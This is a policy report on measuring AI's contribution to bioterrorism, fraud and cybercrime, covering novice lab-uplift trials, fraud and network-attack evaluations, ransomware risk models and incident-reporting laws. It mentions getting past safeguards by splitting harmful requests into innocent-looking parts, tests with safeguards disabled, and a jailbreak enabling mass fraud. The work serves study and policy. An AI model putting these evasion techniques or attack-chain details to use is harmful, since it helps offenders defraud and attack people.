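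Software can sometimes suggest which laboratory designed a piece of DNA, because scientists tend to reuse the same parts and methods. *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes a public competition to improve such software. The best teams beat earlier models by ten percentage points, both in naming the right laboratory and in placing it among ten candidates. *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (Camargo and Soares, 2021) reports a method that placed the right laboratory among its top ten candidates 90% of the time.

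These results are for plasmids, small loops of DNA that researchers routinely build and share, and the software chooses among laboratories whose work was in its training data. A person working alone at home would probably not be among them. A list of ten that includes the right laboratory also includes nine innocent ones, but investigators can use it to decide where to start asking questions. Crook and colleagues also measured how confidently software could rule laboratories out.

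Genetic analysis can't show that a chatbot gave advice. Two people who correctly follow the same procedure will produce the same germ, whether they learned it from a supervisor, a textbook or an AI model. A program that designed a new sequence might leave a recognisable pattern in it, but help with planning or with a failed experiment leaves no mark on the DNA. Investigators need the attacker's devices or an AI company's records to find out about that kind of help.

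### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Dolnik describes the letters as a first for a classical biological warfare agent.

It was soon clear that the attack was deliberate, and the FBI had the letters, but the investigation still took more than eight years. The FBI focused for a time on one scientist, but the government later cleared him and paid millions of dollars to settle his lawsuit. Investigators then used genetic differences among the spores to link them to a flask at an army laboratory in Maryland. They came to suspect Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist there who was responsible for the flask. He took his own life in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

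No court tested that conclusion. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link to the flask but did not prove one. Other people also had access to the flask, so even a certain match would not have identified the sender.

A count of AI-attributed attacks would depend on investigations like this one. If a similar attack happened in 2027 and took as long to investigate, it might not appear in the count until 2035, and experts might still dispute the findings. Meanwhile, governments would have to make decisions without knowing whether to count the attack as AI-attributed.

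Chat logs could show much sooner whether an attacker had used AI. In January 2025, police in Las Vegas announced that a man who had blown up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel days earlier had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him only publicly available information. He was also a serving special forces soldier, so he may well have managed without it. The same doubt about whether AI had mattered could arise after a biological attack.

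### Earlier signals

Governments and companies could also count events that come before an attack. They would need a measure of exposure to turn each count into a rate.

| Signal | What to count | What to divide it by |
|---|---|---|
| DNA orders | Orders that still look suspicious after a check on the customer | All orders screened |
| Requests to AI models | Users who persist with dangerous requests | All active users |
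| Disrupted plots | Plots in which someone took a real step towards obtaining an agent | Tips and investigations |
| Pathogen surveillance | Findings with no likely natural explanation | Samples tested |

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. Most matches come from scientists with good reasons, such as vaccine research, so the number of flags is a poor measure of the threat. Suppose companies screen a million orders a year, flag all five that come from would-be attackers, and wrongly flag 0.5% of the rest. That would produce about 5,005 flags. If the number of orders from would-be attackers doubled, the total would rise to about 5,010, or by 0.1%. A change in the list of dangerous sequences would have a much larger effect.

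Checking the customer rules out most of the innocent orders. A proposal published by Harvard's Belfer Center would require companies to screen all but the shortest orders, verify customers and report failed checks. If every company followed the same rules, officials could calculate the number of failed checks per million orders. At present, a suspicious customer turned away by one company can try another, and the two may count that person twice or not at all.

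AI developers have a similar problem when they count blocked requests. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. Some people who ask such questions are students, novelists or people testing the safeguards, and a stricter filter will block more of them. A developer could correct for changes in its filter by running one unchanged version on a random sample of conversations from each year. It would also need to count people rather than messages, because one persistent user can send hundreds. The rate would still exclude anyone who used an open-weight model.

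Disrupted plots are closer to actual attacks, and START's dataset includes them. Binder thinks abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do. Of 32 plots that their planners abandoned, at least 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons. If AI persuaded such planners to continue with their biological plans, the number of abandoned plots would fall while the danger rose.

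The number of plots that police discover also depends on how hard they look. Binder notes that changes in the number of abandoned and disrupted plots seem to follow increases in enforcement. Countries also disclose different amounts. About 35% of the people in START's dataset of individual offenders operated in the United States, probably because American courts publish more. A usable rate would require police in several countries to report plots under the same definition, along with the number of tips they investigated. If police also recorded whether they had searched suspects' chat histories, researchers could distinguish plots without AI from plots in which nobody had checked for it.

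Pathogen surveillance, such as testing sewage or samples from hospital patients, works like a measure of total harm because it can detect an outbreak whatever the cause. Unusual findings will increase as laboratories test more samples, so researchers should compare the same sites over time and calculate the rate of unusual findings per sample. Even then, nearly all the findings will have natural causes. Surveillance is far more useful for giving doctors time to respond than for estimating how often people attempt attacks.

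### Trials of AI help in the laboratory

The clearest evidence about what AI adds comes from experiments, because they can include a comparison group without AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

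For eight weeks, participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on standard laboratory tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
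| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main result was well within what chance could produce. Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant, and that comparison is weaker because it leaves out people who dropped out. The AI group got further on average, and more of its members completed the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

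The trial therefore doesn't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A conventional test would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

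The result still surprised the 77 forecasters whom Parry and colleagues had asked to predict it. Their median forecast for the AI group was 27%, and virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median forecaster put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial were to find that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

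AI models' scores on knowledge tests had suggested a much larger effect. According to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about their own specialties. One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing a task or watching someone else do it. This explanation fits the finding that participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any AI model.

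The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, for example about which DNA fragments to use, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Hong and colleagues had also noticed such errors. People in the AI group asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to choose the right ones.

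If novices failed because the AI's answers were wrong, a repeat of the trial with today's models could find a substantial effect, whereas more accurate answers would help only a little if the novices lacked practice. Rodriguez and colleagues' evidence makes it hard to dismiss wrong answers as the explanation. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on lab inexperience as a safeguard, because the simplest path to misuse needs only basic lab skills. Forecasters in Parry and colleagues' second survey were less worried, expecting only 7% of an AI group to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

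AI has helped novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people with limited training on eight sets of biosecurity-related biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Trials that recruit only novices could therefore miss the people whom AI helps most.

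Most other trials have been small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory trials from 2025. One, by Anthropic, had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. The other had ten, and its results slightly favoured AI. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a trial in which novices wrote plans for a biological weapon with the help of either Beam, the company's new model, or an existing model, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. But the comparison was sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model, because an attacker who can't get Beam could use Kimi K3 instead. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

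Even a large trial with current models would measure only part of what an attacker needs. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, combine the separate tasks into one project, or hide what they were doing. A real attacker would have to do all of this, but might have years instead of eight weeks.

Automation could change which skills matter. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the equipment. People built and stocked the laboratory and dealt with some equipment failures, and its developers did not test how much it would help a novice. A trial could compare novices who send requests to such a laboratory with novices who do the work by hand. If those using the automated laboratory did much better, attackers'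 lack of practice would no longer offer much protection, and controlling access to these laboratories would become more important.

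## Can tests and risk models estimate what the statistics cannot?

Tests and risk models can estimate AI's effect on cybercrime and fraud without waiting for crime statistics, but the results depend heavily on expert judgement. Researchers measure or estimate how much AI helps with each step of a crime, then apply that uplift to the harm that would occur anyway:

AI-caused harm = baseline harm × (uplift − 1)

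If offenders would take $10 million without AI and AI multiplies their takings by 1.2, AI causes $2 million in losses. Even small percentage increases matter when the baseline is large. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate baseline damage at $500 billion a year and calculate that an increase of about 2% would add $10 billion, while 0.2% would add $1 billion. No crime total is precise enough to show changes of that size.

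### Testing AI models on fraud

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested how far AI models will help a fraudster. Its paper *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* covers romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. In each scenario, the testers posed as a person without technical skills, a technically skilled person, and an organised group. They made a series of requests, as a real offender would.

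AISI scored the answers for actionability and information access, using criteria it had developed with law enforcement experts. Actionability measures whether someone could use the answer directly in a fraud. Information access measures whether the model gathered relevant information better than a basic web search would.

Across more than 20,000 tests of 14 models, 88.5% of answers scored low on actionability and 67.5% scored low on information access. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. Larger and newer models were no more helpful. Splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts worked better than asking openly, but the answers were still of limited use.

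AISI concludes that text models currently give fraudsters limited help. This fairly describes the average answer, but a fraudster can choose the most helpful model. Suppose 6% of all answers were useful and all the useful ones came from 3 of the 14 models. If AISI had tested each model equally often, those three would have given useful answers 28% of the time (6% × 14 ÷ 3).

A model that refuses to help also scores low, however capable it is. The lack of a trend among newer models is therefore good news about safeguards, but it doesn't show how much those models would help someone who got past them.

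Researchers also can't convert the scores into losses, because nobody sent the messages to potential victims. To do so, they would need experiments like the one in which 7,700 people received phishing emails. AISI tested only text, so the results don't cover cloned voices or fake video.

### A model of nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by the AI risk organisation SaferAI and outside experts, estimates losses in dollars. It multiplies four factors:

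Expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers applied this formula to nine scenarios, first without AI and then with the best AI available in October 2025.

| Attack | Attacker | Expected loss with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Lone amateur | Higher (largest rise) |
| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three people | Higher |
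| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | One to three people | Higher |
| Flooding a bank's or shop's website with traffic | About ten professionals | Higher |
| Ransomware against small and medium-sized firms | About ten professionals | Higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | About ten professionals | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity company | State-level hackers | Higher |
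| Sabotage of a major electricity company | State-level hackers | Higher |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | Top unit of a leading state | Lower |

They chose common, realistic attacks in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so the seven increases don't mean AI increases seven-ninths of all cybercrime.

The researchers estimated the baseline from crime data and case studies, and one expert reviewed each scenario. To account for AI, they linked each factor to scores on two hacking tests. Cybench uses puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Experts judged, for example, how often a ransomware group would break in if its AI could solve a given task and all the easier ones. When a new model scores higher, anyone can look up the matching estimate without consulting the experts again.

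This takes a lot of expert time. For small-firm ransomware alone, ten factors and five tasks per test meant 50 estimates for each expert. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine made estimates, discussed them and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented experts, such as a malware analyst. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

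AI that could solve every task in the two tests would raise expected losses well above the October 2025 level. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of groups attacking small firms but hardly changed the number attacking large ones.

The two decreases in the table may be partly a product of the method. The AI "experts" argued that unreliable tools could slow attackers down, but they also gave much narrower ranges than the baseline had. For quantities such as damage, the model calculates an average from three values:

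Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the most likely baseline damage is $1 million, with a range of $0.2 million to $10 million, which gives an average of $2.4 million. If an estimator then puts the most likely damage with AI at $1.1 million, with a range of $0.8 million to $1.5 million, the average is only $1.1 million. The expected loss falls by about half even though the most likely damage rises.

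The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published them mainly so that other experts could see where they disagree.

### From baseline to added harm in one scenario

In the small-firm ransomware scenario, a group of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in a public website or device, steals files and encrypts the originals. The victims have 75 to 250 employees. The researchers estimated the number of such groups in steps:

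1. About 700 affiliates (people or groups that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others) are active, and 200 of them are ten-person groups.
2. About 40% of those groups attack firms of this size, which leaves 80.
3. About 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, which leaves 32.
4. About 29% of the 32 break in through software flaws, which leaves roughly 10.

The estimate was 200 attempts per group per year. Ten people seemed able to make about 150 attempts, while past successes implied about 350. An attempt succeeds only if the group completes every step.

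| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Break in | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Find valuable systems and files | 85% |
| Spread through the network | 65% |
| Collect the files | 90% |
| Keep control of the infected computers | 90% |
| Copy the files out | 85% |
| Encrypt the originals | 80% |
| All nine | 6.4% |

The full model draws each factor's value at random from a range, but the most likely values are enough to show how it works. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would succeed about 128 times a year (10 × 200 × 6.4%). About 30% of victims pay, and the groups aim for an average ransom of around $100,000, so they would collect about $3.8 million, which is less than the victims' full losses.

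Now suppose, with invented figures, that AI increases the number of groups from 10 to 12 and attempts per group from 200 to 250. It also raises the chance of breaking in from 60% to 70% and of running malicious code from 50% to 60%. The uplift is:

(12 ÷ 10) × (250 ÷ 200) × (70 ÷ 60) × (60 ÷ 50) = 2.1

AI would add roughly $4.2 million a year in ransoms, bringing the total to about $8 million. No single factor would rise by more than 25%, but together the increases would more than double the total.

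AI has little room to improve steps that already succeed often. If it raised the success rate for spreading through a network from 65% to 100%, the number of successful attacks would rise by only 54%. The AI estimators also expected little effect on whether victims pay, which they thought depended mainly on the victims' finances, backups and insurance. Lyne and MacColl, however, expect AI to help ransomware groups most after the break-in. If searching stolen data with AI raised the share of victims who pay from 30% to 45%, ransoms would increase by half without any extra break-ins.

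The baseline may be too low. It implies about 1.3 successful attacks a year for each of the 100 people involved, but the researchers' historical evidence suggests three or four. The scenario is also very narrow. Its $3.8 million is less than 0.5% of the ransom payments Chainalysis traced in 2025, so covering most cybercrime this way would take many more scenarios.

### How far the estimates could be wrong

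Multiplying many factors also multiplies their errors. If each of ten factors could be 30% too high or too low, independently of the others, the result would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.3. If all ten were 30% too high, the result would be almost 14 times the true value (1.3¹⁰).

Experts could easily err in the same direction. All nine saw the same baseline, and the people who agreed to take part may worry more about AI than those who declined. One AI model generated all five invented experts, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

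Human experts and the AI model both supplied estimates for the small-firm scenario. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the AI model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The increase in total losses based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large as the increase based on the AI model's. The AI model's estimates for the eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore be too low. But the human experts' estimates may be too high, just as forecasters overestimated how many novices with AI would complete a set of laboratory tasks.

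The choice of tests is another weakness. Amateur phishing had the largest rise, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures the ability to deceive people, so the estimators had to infer how well AI would write a fraudulent email from how well it solves hacking problems. Tests like AISI's fraud scenarios would be more relevant.

The model also assumes that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI and can get past its safeguards. Roughly:

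Actual uplift = 1 + share of attackers who use AI fully × (full uplift − 1)

If only 20% of the ransomware groups did so, the uplift in the example would fall from 2.1 to 1.22. Criminals may not adopt a capability they don't need. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, sees good evidence that attackers use AI for phishing and for copying websites, but no rise in attacks on previously unknown flaws. Old flaws still work, so attackers have little reason to look for new ones. Sanabria still expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack.

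The model holds defences fixed, partly because its designers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. But defenders have started using it too. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials of leading models in protecting public bodies. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* cites Chichester, an official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who says the government is finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find. If faster repairs meant that attackers using AI had a 50% chance of breaking in, instead of the 70% in the example, the uplift would be 1.5 instead of 2.1. A small firm with no security staff might not benefit.

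### How quickly a measured capability can change

AISI's tests on simulated company networks show how quickly an estimate can go out of date. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which AISI describes as a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The network was small and weakly defended. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

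AISI then built harder networks with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security, and AISI had not planted a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

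GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of doing that, so the result was very unlikely to be luck. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on others. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further limits: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

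In separate tests, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

Harm data arrive much more slowly. The FBI's latest annual figures cover 2025, and Verizon's latest report covers breaches up to October of that year. Both periods ended before any model had completed even the weakly defended network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has told organisations to reassess their resilience now, without waiting for harm data.

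Turning off the safeguards makes the test less like an attack with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the test may show what attackers will have later. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tests, and it later measured a smaller gap. It cautions that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps that began with Mythos Preview. If they do, criminals could get a similar model without safeguards.

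### GovAI's proposal for a standing panel

Lukosiute and colleagues propose a standing panel that would use evidence about real offenders to judge whether AI has increased cybercrime. The panel would choose representative attack chains (the steps from preparation to payment) and define signs of AI adoption for each. It would then judge whether uplift had passed a threshold, such as $100 billion in added damage a year.

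They suggest looking for AI-generated code in malicious software, discussions of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the jobs that fraud operations offer. These signs show adoption, so the panel would also need evidence that AI had increased harm. For three kinds of crime, the evidence might be:

| Attack chain | Sign of adoption | Sign of uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Small-firm ransomware | AI-generated code in the ransomware | More successful attacks per group |
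| Romance fraud | Fewer jobs for people who chat with victims | More victims, or larger losses, per offender |
| Phishing | Forum users recommend an AI tool they have used | More recipients give away their passwords |

Each sign could have another cause. A fraud operation might advertise fewer jobs because police had raided it, for example.

The panel's main advantage over the nine-scenario model is that it would look at what offenders do instead of assuming that they all use AI. It could still use the model's arithmetic. If two members disagreed about ransomware, they could each estimate every factor and see whether they disagreed about break-ins or payments.

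### How to check the panel's judgement

A panel could meet for years without anyone knowing whether its judgements were right. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same problem for risk models in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, because data on harm clearly caused by AI are scarce. They point out that numerical predictions at least allow a rough check, since a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage should be reviewed if the yearly figures don't change.

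That check works only for large claims, because the FBI's yearly totals vary so much. If US losses in 2026 came in near the expected $29 billion, that would count heavily against a conclusion by the panel that AI had doubled online crime, but it would neither support nor contradict a conclusion that AI had added 20%.

For smaller effects, the panel could make forecasts about things that someone will soon measure. Members might give the probability that the typical time from break-in to data theft will fall below a stated number of hours next year, using records from the same incident response firms. Each member should write down a probability before the discussion, so that one confident speaker doesn't sway the rest. A standard measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is:

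Score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a panel that did no better over many forecasts would have shown no skill. Good scores wouldn't prove that the panel's estimates of uplift were right, because nobody can observe the counterfactual, but poor scores would be a reason to distrust those estimates.

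A blind test could check whether the panel can recognise AI use. Security teams, half of them using AI, could attack test networks and give the panel only the traces investigators would normally find. If members couldn't tell the two groups apart, their signs of adoption would be of little use for real attacks. The test would also measure uplift directly, by showing whether the teams with AI succeeded more often or worked faster.

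Before seeing the evidence, the panel would also need to publish its threshold, its baseline and the findings that would change its mind. Otherwise it could lower the threshold after an alarming case or raise it under pressure from an AI company. Some of the best evidence would come from insurers and incident response firms, which rarely publish their records. A second panel with access to the same records could judge them independently. A large disagreement between the two would show that the conclusion depended more on who sat on the panel than on the evidence.

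## Which measure should policy decisions use?

The right measure depends on the decision. A government that pays for victim support needs to know the total harm, while a company deciding whether to change a chatbot needs to know how much the chatbot helps offenders. The AI laws passed so far mostly require developers to report single serious incidents, although most of the damage from cybercrime and fraud comes from many smaller losses.

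### What each decision needs

Governments should base funding for victim support and general defences on total harm. Someone who has lost their savings needs the same help whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages, and a bank that delays suspicious payments can stop both kinds of fraud. Only 2.2% of the FBI's complaints for 2025 referred to AI, so a fund reserved for AI fraud would exclude nearly all complainants.

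Officials need only a few well-documented cases to warn the public. If callers with cloned voices deceive three grandparents in one city, police can describe the scam to the public the same week. But a handful of cases doesn't show how common a scam is, so officials should check complaint and survey figures before building a national campaign around it.

An AI company improving a model's safeguards should start with its records of misuse, which contain the requests that got past those safeguards. It should then test whether the model's answers helped more than the next best tool would have. If a fraudster could find the same text with a search engine, blocking it would inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone.

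An unreleased model has no harm totals or attributed cases, so a decision to restrict its release has to rest on tests and risk models. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, companies already set capability thresholds that trigger closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards, then assess whether a model has reached them. The tests should compare the new model with models that offenders can already use.

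In a lawsuit, the question is what AI did in one particular case, so the best evidence is something like a chat log. Statistics help only if the effect is large. If offenders who use AI commit 1.25 times as many frauds as they would without it, the chance that one of their frauds would not otherwise have happened is:

1 − (1 ÷ uplift) = 1 − (1 ÷ 1.25) = 20%

Civil courts often require a probability of causation above 50%, which would mean an uplift of more than 2. Some American courts have used the same reasoning in cases where people claimed a drug had made them ill. Even a high probability wouldn't settle whether the AI company should pay as well as the offender.

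To judge whether a rule worked, governments should compare total harm where the rule applied with total harm where it didn't. A count of AI-attributed cases could rise because of the rule itself. If a new law made banks ask every fraud victim whether AI was used, the count might double with no change in crime. Lawmakers should also work out beforehand how large an effect would have to be to show up in the data. A rule that prevented 5% of fraud could be well worth having, but nobody could see its effect in the FBI's totals.

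### Damage thresholds

Some companies and laws define catastrophic risk partly by an amount of money. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to increase cybercrime to add such an amount in a year:

Increase needed = added yearly harm ÷ yearly baseline

The table uses their baseline of $500 billion, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The last column compares the central figure with the 39% increase needed for an AI effect to show in the FBI's yearly totals.

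| Added yearly harm | Increase needed (central baseline) | Increase needed (range of baselines) | Share of FBI detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 20% | 10% to 100% | about half |
| $10 billion | 2% | 1% to 10% | about a twentieth |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.1% to 1% | about 1/200 |

Crime totals therefore can't show that AI has added $1 billion or $10 billion. An extra $100 billion might be visible, but only if the true baseline is near the bottom of the range, where it would double the total. Anyone who uses these thresholds has to rely on tests, risk models or an expert panel.

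Lukosiute and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, OpenAI's safety framework put catastrophic damage at "hundreds of billions" of dollars and xAI's put it at $1 billion. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, referred to a level similar to OpenAI's, but its 2025 version gave no figure. California, New York and Illinois use $1 billion in property damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

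The three state laws count only damage from a single incident, and company frameworks also typically concern single events. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. It lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk that companies must assess, and Lukosiute and colleagues think this could include many smaller attacks that together do serious damage.

Whether a dollar figure applies to a single event or a yearly total matters more than the figure itself. $1 billion is a tiny part of the yearly damage from cybercrime, and AI may already have added that much. But very few single attacks cause $1 billion in damage. The 2017 WannaCry attack cost at most about $10 billion, and the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost about $2.5 billion.

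A company can also set a single-event threshold too high. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* concludes that a $100 billion attack on the grid is a poor threshold for triggering costly safeguards against that scenario. AI that let less skilled attackers do that much damage would probably create worse dangers elsewhere. The leading states may already be able to launch such an attack, but fear of retaliation deters them. A $10 billion attack looks much easier, so it may be a more useful threshold.

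### What current rules collect

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model.

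For cyberattacks and theft, the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only what a model does with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a gang used a chatbot to steal $2 billion in one attack, this part of the law would not cover the theft as long as people directed the work. The rule for biological weapons is broader because it covers expert-level help to a human attacker.

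New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same definitions but a 72-hour deadline, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the only one of the three laws to require yearly independent audits. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that the industry strongly influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

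| Law | Deadline for incident reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | In force; first yearly summary due 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027; first summary due in 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 |

Outsiders will learn little from the California reports. The public can't obtain them through records requests, and even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The yearly summary will contain only anonymised, combined information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

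California may soon go further. In November 2026 its government published recommendations for wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state has already passed laws creating a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification.

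The EU AI Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents. One applies to providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and the other to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports go to different authorities, which aren't required to combine or publish them. If either duty covered a chatbot used for fraud, it would usually be the second.

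In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's main deadline for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the wider package of changes as mostly cosmetic. But the European Commission is already asking about general-purpose models, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

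Cyber-incident reporting rules apply whether or not the attacker used AI, so the reports come closer to measuring total harm. Under a 2022 US law, operators of critical infrastructure must report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once CISA's final rule applies. Britain requires essential services such as electricity and water to report incidents within 72 hours. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends this duty to more companies and adds a first notice within 24 hours. Such reports could greatly improve the data on serious attacks, but they don't cover fraud against individuals, such as a pensioner who loses money to a fake investment adviser.

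The US Better Cybercrime Metrics Act of 2022 led the National Academies to develop a classification that separates attacks on computers from older crimes, such as fraud, that technology makes easier. The Act also calls for a cybercrime category in national police data and cybercrime questions in the national victimisation survey. The survey questions could be especially useful for tracking total harm if they stay the same from year to year.

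### Harm from many small incidents

A law that applies its threshold to each incident separately can fail to cover harm that is large in total. If one jailbreak enabled 25,000 frauds with an average loss of $40,000, victims would lose $1 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the threshold in SB 53.

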